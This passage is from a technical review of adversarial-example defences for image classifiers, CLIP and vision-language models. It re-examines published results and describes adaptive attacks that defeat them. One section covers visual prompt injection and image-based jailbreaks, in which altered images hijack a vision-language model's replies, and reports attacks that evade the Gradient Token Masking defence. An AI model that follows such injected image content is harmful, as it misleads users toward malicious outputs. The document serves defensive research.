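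$$\delta_1 = \|Z(x+\eta)-Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \|IG(x+\eta)-IG(x)\|_1 .$$

PASA rejects an input if either number falls on the wrong side of a threshold learned from 5,000 clean images. Which side is wrong depends on the data, since noise had a larger effect on adversarial digits than on clean ones but a smaller effect on adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs than on clean ones. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean photographs lie close to decision boundaries and that attacks move them far away, where a little noise has no effect. They chose the amount of noise by trying several levels on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, so the method still depends somewhat on the attacks they used to develop it.

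PASA's AUC averaged 0.93 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet (a common type of image classifier) and 0.79 on an ImageNet ResNet across fourteen attack settings. A simplified version of ML-LOO, which used one layer and no adversarial training data, averaged 0.61 and 0.47. PASA was weaker against small perturbations. Against PGD with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 network, its AUC was 0.83, and it detected 12.8% of the attacks at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

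PASA's two measurements are also less independent than they look. For a single-layer network, Bhusal and colleagues derive that $\delta_2$, the change in the map, is proportional to the change in the network's output. In that case, an attack that makes the output respond normally to noise would make the map respond normally too.

### Fooling the classifier and the map together

The usual reply to worries about adaptive attacks is that an attacker must now change the prediction while keeping the attribution map normal. Jha and colleagues made this argument in 2019. They acknowledged that others had altered attribution maps without altering predictions, but they expected doing both tasks at once to be harder. They did not test an attack that tried to do both.

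Bhusal and colleagues did. Their strongest attack looks for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$L(x^*) + c\,\|IG(x^*)-IG(x)\|_2 + \|Z(x^*)-Z(x)\|_2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary PGD loss, which rewards misclassification. The other two reward keeping the attribution map and the logits close to those of the clean image, and $c$ sets the weight on the map term. Optimizing the full objective from the start worked poorly, so the attack runs ordinary PGD first and then switches to the full objective. The tests used a CIFAR-10 ResNet and a perturbation limit of 0.1, about three times the usual limit. Every version of the attack fooled the classifier every time.

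| Attack | PASA's AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.98 | 0.065 |
| PGD plus the map term | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| PGD plus the logit term | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| PGD plus both terms | 0.69 | 28.33 |

Bhusal and colleagues concluded that PASA remains competitive and stressed how demanding the attack is. They also measured how well the attack on the map alone reproduced the clean image's map. The two maps overlapped by only 43%, compared with 50% for ADV2, an earlier joint attack, against simpler gradient maps. They argued that keeping the wrong label conflicts with restoring the map that belongs to the right one.

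This argument has some merit, but it helps the defender less than it seems to. Half a minute of computing per image is a small obstacle for an attacker. The attacker also doesn't need a perfect copy of the clean map, only one that gets past the threshold, and PASA's AUC fell to 0.75 with an overlap of 43%. Some other attribution methods are even easier to manipulate. Bhusal and colleagues cite work in which attackers made two of them, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, produce maps that mimic clean ones.

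The attacker's objective also omits $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, which measure changes under noise and determine PASA's decision. Its logit term works against the attack because it pulls the image back towards the logits of its correct class. A more direct attack would average over many draws of the noise and push $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ into the accepted range. The AUC of 0.69 is therefore best read as an upper limit on PASA's robustness.

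Bhusal and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that an attacker has trouble removing the difference between clean and adversarial maps when the attribution method satisfies completeness, as integrated gradients does. Completeness alone can't guarantee this, because it fixes only the sum of a map's values. If the network gives the wrong class the same score it gave the right one before the attack, and the baseline scores for the two classes match, then the two maps have equal sums, and completeness doesn't restrict how the values are distributed within each map.

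### Masking adversarial patches

Patches look like a good target for saliency methods, because a small area that controls the prediction ought to stand out.

Digital Watermarking, which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel, looks for unusually dense clusters of large values and masks them before the network classifies the image. Hayes reported 63% accuracy on 400 ImageNet photographs with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image. The defence lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 12%.

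Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested it on the same network, VGG19. They also tested Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence that looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels without using the network's gradients. The table gives accuracy under a many-step version of FGSM.

| Defence | Attack takes the defence into account | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
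|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watermarking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |

In these tests, the attacker could put patches only in the corners of the image. An attacker without this restriction should do at least as well.

Chiang and colleagues attacked Digital Watermarking with a simple method. They used BPDA to get a usable gradient past the masking step, then followed gradients from the masked image to find patches that still worked after masking. They did not need to work out how to produce a misleading saliency map.

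This is the weakness that all these defences share. If $m(x)$ is the mask that the defender derives from the attribution map, the defended network computes

$$f\big(x \odot (1-m(x))\big) ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. An attacker who optimises against $f$ alone has no reason to care where $m(x)$ falls, so the mask often lands on the patch. An attacker who optimises against the whole expression can look for a patch that the mask misses, or one that does enough damage with the part that remains.

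A more recent defence, *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), uses concepts instead of pixel gradients. A tool called CRAFT breaks a network's internal activations into concepts, which are recurring patterns that tend to match recognisable parts of images. For each class, CRAFT ranks the concepts by how much they influence the prediction. For each new image, the defence maps where the top two concepts for the predicted class are most active and blurs the top 5% of pixels in each map. If a patch has fooled the network, this removes evidence for the wrong class. The defence doesn't require knowing the size of the patch.

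Mehrotra and colleagues compared it with PatchCleanser, a defence that covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the resulting predictions. The test used Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Defence | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Concept-based masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

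The comparison used PatchCleanser with three masks instead of its usual six. With fewer masks, each has to be larger to cover every possible patch position. Larger masks hide more of the image, so this setting may have lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy. Unlike the concept-based method, PatchCleanser can prove that certain images are safe from any patch of a given size.

The bigger problem is that Mehrotra and colleagues left attacks aimed at the defence itself to future work. The patch columns include only images on which a patch had already fooled the undefended network. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the defence might design a patch that manipulates the concept activations. Digital Watermarking also looked good until someone tested it against attacks designed to beat it. Accuracy also depends heavily on the amount of blurring. Against the 3% patch, it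 fell from 95.9% to 52.1% when 2% of the pixels were blurred instead of 5%. An attacker who moved even part of the patch's influence outside the blurred area might therefore gain a lot.

Some patches avoid the saliency peak even though the attacker knows nothing about the defence. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tried to make patches that people can't see. They choose a spot where the network is sensitive and the picture has enough texture to hide changes, then alter the pixels there without changing their basic colour. In a study, 28 participants picked out these patches 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for patches from a standard PGD attack.

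Dutta and Zhang then computed attention maps with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that uses the activations of a network's last convolutional layer. In about 70% of the attacked images, the point of highest attention lay outside the patch. They also tested the images against six patch defences. Under one of these, Digital Watermarking, the invisible patches made the network answer "toaster" 89.8% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the original, conspicuous kind of adversarial patch. They built the attack using only the undefended network. The patches covered 14% of the image, much more than the 2% in Hayes's test, and Dutta and Zhang say that the method becomes less effective as patches shrink. Even so, the result contradicts the assumption that whatever controls the prediction must be the most salient part of the image.

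### Masking with a proof

Masking can work without an accurate map. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, start by limiting how much of the network a patch can reach. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each feature in the final layer depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, so a small patch can affect most of them. PatchGuard uses networks whose features each depend on a much smaller region, for instance 17 by 17 pixels. For a patch $p$ pixels wide, features that each see $r$ pixels, and a spacing of $s$ pixels between neighbouring features, the patch can only affect features inside a square window of width

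$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil .$$

A 32-pixel patch with $r = 17$ and $s = 8$ gives a window six features wide.

Each feature provides evidence for or against each class, and PatchGuard sets negative evidence to zero. For every class, it slides a window of width $w$ over the features, finds the position with the most evidence for that class, and discards the evidence there. It then adds up the rest and predicts the class with the highest total.

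The window may land in the wrong place, but the proof still holds. Take any wrong class. Let $t$ be its evidence outside the window that the patch can affect, and let $e$ be its evidence inside. The attacker controls $e$ but not $t$. PatchGuard discards the window with the most evidence, which contains some amount $e'$. The attacker's window was one of the candidates, so $e' \ge e$, and the remaining evidence is

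$$t + e - e' \le t .$$

If the attacker raises $e$ a lot, PatchGuard removes it. If the attacker keeps $e$ low to avoid the mask, PatchGuard removes at least as much evidence elsewhere. In either case, the wrong class can't end up with more than $t$.

Xiang and colleagues assume the worst case for the correct class, in which the attacker erases all evidence for that class inside the patch's window and PatchGuard then mistakenly discards the best remaining window. If the correct class still scores higher than every wrong class for every possible patch position, no patch of that size can change the answer. A program can check this for each image, and the share of images that pass is the certified accuracy.

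| Dataset | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 2% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% |

These are lower bounds, unlike the accuracy figures for Digital Watermarking. The defence reduces accuracy on clean images, since a network that uses only small regions correctly classifies little more than half of clean ImageNet photographs. The guarantee also covers only a single patch no larger than the defender assumed. An earlier certified defence by Chiang and colleagues trains the network to keep its outputs within provable limits. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, it reached 30.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with patches covering 2.4% of the image, and it required too much computation to run on ImageNet.

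### Suppressing image tokens in vision-language models

Researchers have since applied saliency masking to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. An encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors called image tokens, which the language model processes along with the text. In a visual prompt injection, the attacker alters the image to control the model's reply, for example to make it recommend a malicious website.

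In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took a picture that reliably hijacked a model and zeroed a few neighbouring tokens at a time, moving along the sequence. This made little difference at most positions but sharply reduced the attack's success rate at a few, so the attack seemed to depend on a small share of the tokens.

Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), tries to find those tokens. Let $e_j$ be image token $j$, and let $h_1$ be the activations in the model's last layer as it prepares the first token of its reply. GTM scores each image token by how strongly it affects the size of $h_1$:

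$$s_j = \big\| \nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2 \big\|_2 .$$

The method sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero, and the model then answers as usual. The defense adds one partial forward and backward pass, which raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

A more obvious score, based on the probability of the reply's first token, works badly when the attacker's text and the model's normal reply begin the same way, say with "I", because the first token then carries little information about the attack. In those cases, attacks still succeeded 30.91% of the time after masking with this score and 24.55% after masking with GTM. When the first tokens differed, the rate was 0.91% with both methods.

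Zhang and colleagues also prove that GTM ranks the tokens in almost the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full objective would, assuming that the direction in which $h_1$ must move to produce the rest of the attacker's text is roughly the direction of $h_1$ itself. The proof depends mostly on this assumption, which need not hold for language models in general.

GTM did very well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. One family of injections succeeded 90.54% of the time on the model Qwen2-VL without a defence and never with GTM. For image-based jailbreaks with a limit of 32/256, GTM lowered the success rate from 82.73% to 0.91%, while ASTRA, a defence based on activation steering, lowered it to 15.45%. Attacks that altered both the picture and the text were harder to stop. GTM lowered the success rate of one of them, JPS, from 97.69% to 20.19% on a standard set of harmful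 requests.

With GTM, Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, fell from 62.3 to 56.8. On a test of finding very small objects in large photographs, accuracy fell from 67.62% to 61.75%. These results, reported in the appendix, suggest a larger loss in ordinary performance than the main text does, which describes it as virtually zero. Tokens with high scores evidently matter for ordinary questions too.

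Zhang and colleagues then tested GTM against two attacks that had full knowledge of it. One adds a penalty on the average score of the tokens that GTM would mask, which encourages the optimiser to spread the attack's influence over more tokens. The other runs GTM at every step and updates the picture using gradients from the tokens that remain unmasked, much as Chiang and colleagues did with Digital Watermarking. Both attacks had 1,000 steps. The table shows how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

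| Perturbation limit | No defence | GTM, ordinary attack | GTM, attack with score penalty | GTM, attack that runs GTM at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.73% | 0.91% | 4.55% | 19.09% |
| 64/256 | 68.18% | 0.00% | 26.36% | 31.82% |

At the larger limit, an attack that had never worked against GTM succeeded almost a third of the time, nearly half its success rate with no defence. GTM still blocked many of these attempts and did better than Digital Watermarking.

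The true success rates could be higher. Every picture allowed at 32/256 is also allowed at 64/256, so a perfect optimiser should do at least as well with the larger limit. But without a defence, the success rate fell from 82.73% to 68.18% when the limit was raised, which suggests that the optimiser missed some attacks that exist. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing GTM's all-or-nothing mask with a smooth approximation, so that gradients could pass through the choice of tokens, but the attack made no meaningful progress in 10,000 steps. They attribute this to conflicting gradients, though gradient masking could also explain it.

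## 2022: nine test-time defences re-evaluated

In 2022, Croce and colleagues tailored an attack to each of nine published image-classifier defences that run an iterative procedure at test time. None of the nine uses an interpretability signal to decide what to change. They are relevant here because, like the interpretability-guided methods, they add an input-dependent correction to a trained network, and because Kulkarni and Weng later compared IG-Defense with three of them.

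Seven of the nine defences purify the input. They typically run an optimisation much like PGD on the incoming image, but with the objective of making it look clean instead of getting it misclassified. Some take that objective from the classifier itself, and others from a second network, such as one trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. The other two defences, SODEF and closed-loop control, adapt the model's internal computation instead.

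The table shows the robust accuracy of each defence and its base model on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255.

| Defence | What it does to each input | Reported | Re-measured | Base model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Lets the features settle towards stable points | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Adds corrections to the activations of each layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
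| Hedge Defense | Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the model's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| SOAP | Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD | Makes the image look clean to a second network | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | Does the same, using the base model's activations | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
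| Contrastive reversal | Restores similarities between altered copies | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Five of the defences (SODEF, Hedge Defense, anti-adversary, AID-purifier and contrastive reversal) were added to base models that were already robust. None improved on its base model, and four did worse, by 1 to 5.5 points. Most of these tests used 1,000 images, so one point is ten images. The smaller losses are therefore weak evidence that a defence does harm, though they are better evidence against the reported gains.

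The other four started from base models with little or no robustness. Three of them added about four to six points. ADP added 33.7 points to a network that had no robustness, but it remains well below the adversarially trained networks in the table and takes 176 times as long per image. AID-purifier did better on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 25.0%. The base model there was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% with standard adversarial training.

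Closed-loop control is the closest of the nine to the steering methods that researchers later built for language models, because it adds an offset to the activations of each layer. It chooses the offsets so that the activations move towards a simpler set of patterns learned from training images. An adaptive attack does not have to drive the offsets to zero or compute gradients through the whole optimisation, although the defence's inventors argued that it would have to do both and was therefore infeasible. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy under the original kind of attack, which targets the base model alone. They then treated the finished offsets as constants and took the gradient of the final forward pass only. This crude approximation lowered accuracy to 9.5%, and APGD with the same approximation lowered it to 5.6%.

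### SODEF and the attacks that were clean images

SODEF replaces the end of a classifier with a layer that works like a physical system settling down. The base network turns the image into features $z(0)$, and the layer then lets them evolve according to a learned rule $g$ until time $T = 5$:

$$z(T) = z(0) + \int_0^T g(z(t))\, dt .$$

Training shapes $g$ so that the system has stable resting points. If an attack shifts the features slightly, they should return to the same resting point, leaving the answer unchanged. This can only help if the attacked features still start near the correct resting point.

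The original evaluation ran AutoAttack directly on SODEF. It also ran AutoAttack on SODEF's base model, an adversarially trained network, and transferred the resulting adversarial examples to SODEF. It reported an improvement from 53.69% to 57.76%. Transferring from the base model was sensible, but AutoAttack is poorly suited to this.

AutoAttack tests whether a model can be fooled on a given image. If the attack fails, or the model already misclassified the image, AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged. This doesn't affect a test of the base model, but in a transfer test, which gives the same images to a second model, the unchanged images are counted as attacks. SODEF's base model withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of the 1,000 test images, so more than half of the transferred "attacks" on SODEF had no perturbation.

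A failed attack can still help an attacker, because it may have brought the image so close to the base model's decision boundary that a defence's slight change to the computation can push it across. Returning the original image discards that progress. The successful examples are also weak, because AutoAttack doesn't make a mistake more confident once it has found one. As with AmI, a slightly different network can easily classify an image correctly if it is just past the boundary.

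Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the base model with three losses and kept the perturbation that raised each loss most, whether or not it fooled the base model. They counted an attack as successful if any of the resulting images fooled SODEF.

| Perturbation limit | Base model | SODEF, AutoAttack examples | SODEF, high-loss examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
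| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

Both versions of the attack used the same base model, and neither used SODEF's gradients. Changing only which images were passed on turned a seven-point gain into a small loss. The pattern was the same with a larger base model, which had a robust accuracy of 66.56% on its own. With the defence added, SODEF's paper reported 71.28%, while the new test measured 64.20%.

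Hedge Defense had the same problem. It looks for a small change to the image that raises the loss for all $K$ classes together:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(x+\delta), k\big) .$$

Hedge Defense assumes that wrong answers rest on steeper gradients than right ones, so its change to the input should undo a wrong answer and barely affect a right one. Its inventors noticed that plain PGD often beat AutoAttack against it, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack. This is probably because AutoAttack left some images unperturbed. When Croce and colleagues transferred AutoAttack-style examples, Hedge Defense scored 69.2%, and with high-loss examples it scored 65.9%.

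That still looked better than the base model's 63.0%. Croce and colleagues then attacked the defence itself, using a version that needs less computation because it takes 5 optimisation steps instead of 20. They averaged gradients over four runs because the defence starts from random noise. The worst-case robust accuracy over both attacks was 61.0%. On two other base models, Hedge Defense left robust accuracy at 59.2% for one and raised it from 45.0% to 45.2% for the other.

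### The anti-adversary defence and the decision boundary

The anti-adversary defence takes the model's first answer as a pseudo-label, $\hat y = \arg\max_k f(x)_k$, and then adjusts the image in two gradient steps to make the model more confident in that answer:

$$x' \approx \arg\min_{x'} L\big(f(x'), \hat y\big) .$$

The defence raises the model's confidence in its answer but almost never changes the answer. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 55%, the defence might raise that to 99%. If an attack has already changed the answer to "dog", the defence raises the probability of "dog" instead. An image that fools the base model will therefore almost always fool the defended one.

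The defence does change the information an attacker gets. The model's confidence is high nearly everywhere, so the loss is nearly flat and gives PGD little gradient to follow. Square Attack is also affected because it relies on the model's scores. This is pure gradient masking, and it explains how the defence reached 79.2% in its own paper's tests, which left out transfer attacks.

Croce and colleagues used RayS, a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. The original paper had also tried an attack of this kind and found 86.0% for both models, compared with 88.0% on clean images. That attack hardly worked even on the undefended network, so it was a weak test of the defence. Transferring APGD examples from the base model reduced robust accuracy further, to 63.7% for both models.

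### The checklist

No single attack was the strongest against all nine defences, so Croce and colleagues recommend a sequence of tests:

1. Transfer attacks from the base model, and consider other models as sources. Pass on the highest-loss image even when the attack failed.
2. Use black-box attacks to check that the defended model beats its base model. Include one that uses scores, such as Square Attack, and one that uses only labels, such as RayS.
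3. Attack the full defence with strong gradient methods, such as APGD with several losses and restarts.
4. If gradients are missing or vanish over many steps, use BPDA. Try several approximations, including gradients from the intermediate images that the defence produces.
5. If the defence is random, average over runs with EoT or fix the random seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the specific defence, and be suspicious if it does worse than a generic one.

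The fourth step mattered most for SOAP, whose purification produces a series of images. Attacking all of them together for 1,000 iterations lowered robust accuracy from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

Croce and colleagues also ask researchers to weigh any gain against the extra computation. They still think the general approach is promising, and suggest that slow inference could become an advantage if it increases the attacker's computation even more than the defender's.

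### CLIP and the return of transfer-only tests

Many of the newer test-time defences protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$ turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. It can therefore handle classes it was not trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification.

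Adversarial training tends to damage this ability, so a defence that leaves the weights alone is attractive. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed Test-Time Counterattack (TTC), which they describe as the first such defence for CLIP. TTC adds weak random noise $n$ to the image and measures how far the embedding moves:

$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|} .$$

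The embeddings of attacked images moved unusually little, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, TTC treats the image as attacked and runs a few PGD steps to push its embedding as far as possible from its starting point. Otherwise it adds only the random noise.

TTC was compared with Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary defence, both adapted to CLIP, and with TeCoA, an adversarially trained version of CLIP. The figures are averages over 16 datasets under ten-step PGD.

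| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| CLIP with anti-adversary | 57.35% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
| CLIP with Hedge Defense | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| CLIP with TTC | 59.75% | 39.17% | 20.63% |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% | 6.51% |

The results that appear to show TTC beating adversarial training on both clean and attacked images come from tests with different attackers. The attack on TeCoA, the adversarially trained model, used that model's own gradients, while the attack on TTC used only the undefended CLIP's gradients because Xing and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the counterattack. When they added TTC to TeCoA, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose by only 2.52 points, even against an attacker who ignored the defence.

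Xing and colleagues cite the 2022 study when discussing limitations. They also describe an adaptive attack that approximates the counterattack with a single step so that gradients can pass through it, but they report no results for this attack.

### An attack on the shared assumption

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, an ICML 2026 paper, re-tested six recent defences for CLIP and found that all six fail under basic adaptive attacks. It traces the failures to a common design. Each defence takes some measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, and uses it to decide whether to keep CLIP's answer or change it. If $s(x)$ is the measurement, scaled so that high values look suspicious, and $r(x)$ is the corrected image, then such a defence computes roughly

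$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \\ f(r(x)) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau . \end{cases}$$

An attacker who fools $f$ while keeping $s$ below the threshold never triggers the correction. The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD, exploits this weakness by manipulating the assumed difference. It avoids computing full gradients through the defence and can be added to existing attacks. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a range of defences.

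The measurements vary considerably. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) uses stronger noise than TTC, and the embeddings of attacked images then move more than those of clean ones, whereas under TTC's weaker noise they move less. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, flip and rotate the image. They expect a clean image's embedding to move in scattered directions and an attacked image's embedding to move in roughly the same direction each time. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* relies on the same pattern.

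Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, compare an image with a blurred copy, because attacks on CLIP depend heavily on fine detail that blurring removes. They offer some evidence that attackers can't easily do without fine detail. An attack restricted to coarse patterns needed a limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as an attack on fine detail at 2/255. But an attacker can keep some fine detail as long as the embeddings of the blurred and original images are similar enough to pass the threshold, and the restricted attack doesn't measure how hard that is.

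These differences come from attacks that were not designed to hide them. The reversal between weak and strong noise suggests that the differences depend heavily on the test conditions. PASA's measurements similarly pointed in opposite directions on digits and photographs.

### Accuracy that rises under attack

ATAC's results more clearly overstate its robustness. On CIFAR-100, it classified 52.65% of clean images correctly and 86.27% of attacked ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photo was taken, the figures were 16.45% and 65.55%. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

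Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, explain how this can happen and call it label leakage. PGD uses the correct label to work out which way to push. Suppose CLIP gets a clean image wrong, and its embedding is $z$. The attack moves it away from the correct class, to $z - v$. A defence that detects the direction of this shift and reverses it with double strength arrives at

$$z - v + 2v = z + v ,$$

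which is closer to the correct class than the clean image was. The attack has in effect told the defence the answer.

Malik and colleagues tested this on two other defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP, which average the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image and move the image's embedding towards and past that average. CLIP misclassified about a third of the study's more than 140,000 images before any attack. The correction fixed almost none of these mistakes when applied to the clean images, but it fixed up to about two-thirds of them after an attack. With strong correction, a model that was 66.5% accurate on clean images reached a measured accuracy of 85.3% under attack. The effect was smaller at Defend-CLIP's published settings, adding 4.5 points at an attack size of 4/255.

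Su and Balogh recognise that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks. They report that it still beats other defences when the attack avoids the flaw, and that it has "nontrivial" robustness to adaptive attacks.

### What the newer defences test

Malik and colleagues avoid label leakage in their own tests by attacking only images that CLIP gets right. Their defence, ReACT-CLIP, measures how much more an image's embedding moves under strong noise than under weak noise. It uses this measurement to set how strongly to correct the image. To decide whether to correct the image, it combines the measurement with a check on whether CLIP's prediction changes when the image is slightly altered.

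Their attacker, though, is unaware of the defence. They computed every attack on the undefended CLIP, and say that TTC and five other CLIP defences were tested the same way. They justify this setting by arguing that CLIP's weights are public and that an attacker may not know what a user has added. That is true of some attackers, but most of the nine defences re-evaluated in 2022 had also looked effective in this setting.

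Over nine datasets, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 58.99% at 1/255 to 64.25% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the perturbation limit, so the attack must have missed some adversarial examples, as in the tests of GTM, although Malik and colleagues present the stability as a strength. PGD probably missed these examples because it uses as much of the limit as it can, and larger perturbations are easier to detect. In a separate test with ten-step PGD, the detector caught 93.24% of attacked images at 1/255 and 100% at 16/255, so an attacker who knew this would make smaller changes.

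Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, reported an attack on their own detector. Their defence, BaP, edits the weights of one layer of CLIP once, without retraining. They first average the shift in that layer's activations between clean and attacked images, and keep the part in directions that are rare in clean images' activations. The edit makes any movement in this direction trigger a strong response in another, which serves as an alarm. When the alarm goes off, BaP adjusts the image to move its activations back towards the usual range. Across 16 datasets, BaP raised average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%.

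The adaptive attack maximises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - \beta \, \max\big(0,\; s(x+\delta) - \tau\big) ,$$

where $f$ is the edited model, $s$ is the alarm's response and $\beta$ sets how much the attack cares about staying below the threshold $\tau$. Wang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet for ten steps at 1/255.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy without BaP | Accuracy with BaP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
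| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

Adding one term to the attack's objective cut BaP's robust accuracy by almost a third. The remaining 27.2% may still overstate its robustness. The attack targets the classifier and the alarm but not the repair step, so it does not search for images that stay misclassified after BaP adjusts them. It also uses the same value of $\beta$ for all images. An attacker could try all four values on each image and keep whichever worked, which could lower that figure but not raise it.

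## 2024: ranking neurons by class and masking the rest

Unlike AmI, Kulkarni and Weng's IG-Defense chooses neurons according to the class the network predicts, and it tries to correct the answer instead of only flagging attacks. It first runs each image through the base model to get a provisional class. It then runs the image through again, keeping only the neurons in a late layer that matter most to that class, and outputs the second answer.

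### What an attack does to a class's neurons

The observation behind the defence goes back to Network Dissection, a method for labelling neurons. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. In an image network, a "neuron" usually means a channel, which is a learned filter that produces a whole map of activations, one for each position in the image. Let $M_j$ be the area where neuron $j$ is most active (its top 1% of activations) and $L_c$ the area that shows concept $c$, such as snow. The neuron gets the label of the concept with the greatest overlap, measured over a set of test images:

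$$\mathrm{IoU}_{j,c} = \frac{|M_j \cap L_c|}{|M_j \cup L_c|} .$$

Bau and colleagues then switched neurons off to see which scenes the network stopped recognising. The last convolutional layer had 512 neurons, and the four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all 512 neurons, the network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing those four lowered accuracy to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they kept only those 20 in that layer, accuracy was still 77.7%.

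They also used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the network mistake a ski resort for a bedroom. The neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the neurons most important to the original class and to the attacker's target changed most. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) had already used Network Dissection to examine how attacks affect activations.

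Kulkarni and Weng measured the effect more systematically. Bau and colleagues had looked at peak activations under successful attacks, but a few images can dominate a peak. Kulkarni and Weng averaged the changes over all images, included failed attacks, and linked neurons directly to classes rather than through concepts such as snow. They ran 50 steps of PGD on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which the table lists by training method. The first four columns of figures give the average change in activation when the attack succeeded, and the last covers failed attacks.

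| Base model | True class's neurons | Wrongly predicted class's neurons | Other classes' neurons | Remaining neurons | True class's neurons, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | −17.8% | +15.8% | −0.7% | −0.4% | −51.0% |
| NuAT | −62.7% | +56.9% | −1.4% | −2.0% | −84.8% |
| OAAT | −21.5% | +20.3% | −0.3% | 0.0% | −52.4% |
| DAJAT | −44.8% | +46.6% | +0.9% | +0.6% | −39.8% |
| TRADES-AWP | −19.8% | +23.3% | +2.8% | +0.5% | −13.4% |
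| Average | −33.3% | +32.6% | +0.2% | −0.2% | −48.3% |

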